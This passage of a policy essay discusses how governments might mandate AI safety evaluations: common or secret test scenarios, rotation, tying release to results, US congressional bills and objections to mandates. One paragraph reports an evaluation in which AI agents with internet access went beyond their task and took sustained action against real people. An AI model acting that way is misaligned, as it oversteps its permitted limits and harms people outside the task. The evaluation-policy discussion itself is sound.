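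To keep results comparable over time, the regulator could leave two of the six common scenarios unchanged for several years and revise the other four as capabilities change.

### Undisclosed scenarios run by government

Government evaluators could write the scenarios themselves, run them on each new model and keep the details secret until they retired them. A developer can't train its model on scenarios it has never seen, so this is probably the best protection against gaming. It might reduce herding too, because companies would have to prepare for a wide range of attacks. But everyone would still depend on the evaluators to think of the right scenarios.

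Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, though not specifically with secret scenarios. One reason it gives is that government expertise and sensitive data are especially valuable for such tests. This argument is strongest for biological weapons, where a realistic scenario may depend on classified information. Microsoft also wants countries to agree on compatible specifications for evaluations, so that a company can reuse its evidence across borders. The executive summary does not mention common scenarios, but to make their specifications compatible, countries would have to agree on many of the fields that a common scenario would define.

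Rotating the scenarios makes them harder to predict, but it also makes results less comparable. If evaluators draw four of 12 scenarios for each model, a model that would do badly in three of the 12 has about a 25 percent chance of facing none of those three, so two identical models could easily get different results. Evaluators can avoid this by using the same four for every model released in a given quarter, although developers that release late in the quarter might find out which scenarios were used.

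Britain would need a new law for this design. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. The parliamentary committee lists this as one of ten gaps in Britain's system.

Government testers also need enough skilled staff to keep up. In a commentary on a proposed American system, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that a requirement to test before release would be effective only if CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, could keep pace with every frontier release. But it thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier labs.

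The tests themselves can be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which the institute gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI reported the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It restricted internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reassessed how it designs the tests, and by October it could resume most of its evaluations. If releases had depended on those tests, regulators would have had to delay every new model during the pause or let some through untested.

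### Making release depend on the result

The regulator could also bar a developer from releasing a model that does too badly. This gives the developer the strongest reason both to reduce the risk and to game the test. Results vary by chance, so a model at the limit might pass half the time. A developer that tested such a model three times and reported only the best result would pass 87.5 percent of the time. To prevent this, the regulator would have to see every run or do the testing itself.

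Someone also has to choose the limit, and testing can't show which limit is right. In the specimen scenario, the regulator might bar a model if more than 10 percent of pairs succeed, or only if more than 30 percent do. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee puts the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds first among the ten gaps it lists. It wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide what risks society should accept. Its summary doesn't discuss whether companies should measure those risks with common scenarios.

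Tying release to the result also makes it much harder to keep the scenarios secret. A developer that expects a new model to earn $20 million a day would lose $1.2 billion from a 60-day delay, so it could justify spending heavily on a lawsuit. It would ask to see the scenario, the scoring and the evidence that both were reasonable. A judge would struggle to decide whether the regulator had acted fairly without seeing the same information. American banks made a similar argument when they sued the Fed.

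Disclosing the scenarios would then let companies game them, which secrecy had prevented. If evaluators used four of their 12 secret scenarios to block a model, and a court made them reveal all four, they would lose a third of their collection in a single lawsuit. A law could let judges and a few approved experts examine the scenarios in private. Or a bad result could trigger further investigation instead of an automatic ban, with the final decision based on evidence the company could see and answer. Investigating further would be slower, but the secret scenarios would stay usable for longer.

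### The proposals in Congress

Three proposals in the US Congress would give the government power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations. The article does not mention common scenarios in any of the three.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the original version in July 2026, seven weeks after a discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. That version required safety frameworks and independent assurance, but it would also have overridden state laws, which ARI criticized in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Trahan's revised version and the other two proposals would leave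 stronger state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent organizations for testing. If developers could choose their own tester, they might look for a lenient one. A common scenario would make this harder because every tester would have to assume the same attacker.

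The SAFE AI Act comes closest to combining government testing with control over releases. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The regulator could probably include common scenarios in those standards, whether or not the Act mentions them.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, describes the proposed legislation as combining strong government oversight with "due process". Due process would give a company grounds to ask how the government had reached its decision. The release does not mention common scenarios.

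Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, the main rules would start in July 2028. If free models stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones, by then anyone could download a model as good as the best closed models of December 2027 to March 2028. Scenarios written when the Act passed would therefore need replacing before they were first used.

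### The case against any mandate

Opponents of a mandate can point out that nobody yet knows which scenarios are right. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that favours independent verification, welcomed the original FRONTIER Act in a statement published by Capitol Releases. "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work," he said. He prefers competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. A verifier could start testing for a new kind of attack the day after noticing it, while a regulator might have to consult the public first.

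A mandate could also give false reassurance. If a model passes six official scenarios and someone then uses it for a seventh kind of attack, the developer can tell a court that it did everything the government asked. Engineers who spend their time on official tests also have less time to look for attacks those tests don't cover. A British mandate would not bind developers in other countries, and the parliamentary committee notes that American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models and that open models are difficult to control after release.

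That last objection applies to almost any national rule. It is also weaker than it looks, because even a delay of four to seven months before criminals can download an equivalent model gives hospitals time to repair their software. Microsoft wants governments and industry to use this period to strengthen the systems that attackers might target, and a common scenario could help them decide which to strengthen first.

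One objection to a mandate is that officials may be able to make results comparable without prescribing a common scenario. If developers had to disclose how many attacks they assumed, an official could recalculate all their results with the same number in a few minutes, and each developer's own estimate would remain visible.

But officials can't recalculate the uplift itself if the developers tested different kinds of people for different lengths of time. Someone has to rerun the tests under the same conditions. Disclosure could therefore replace most prescribed inputs, but regulators would still need to prescribe a common description of the attacker, the time allowed and the comparison group.
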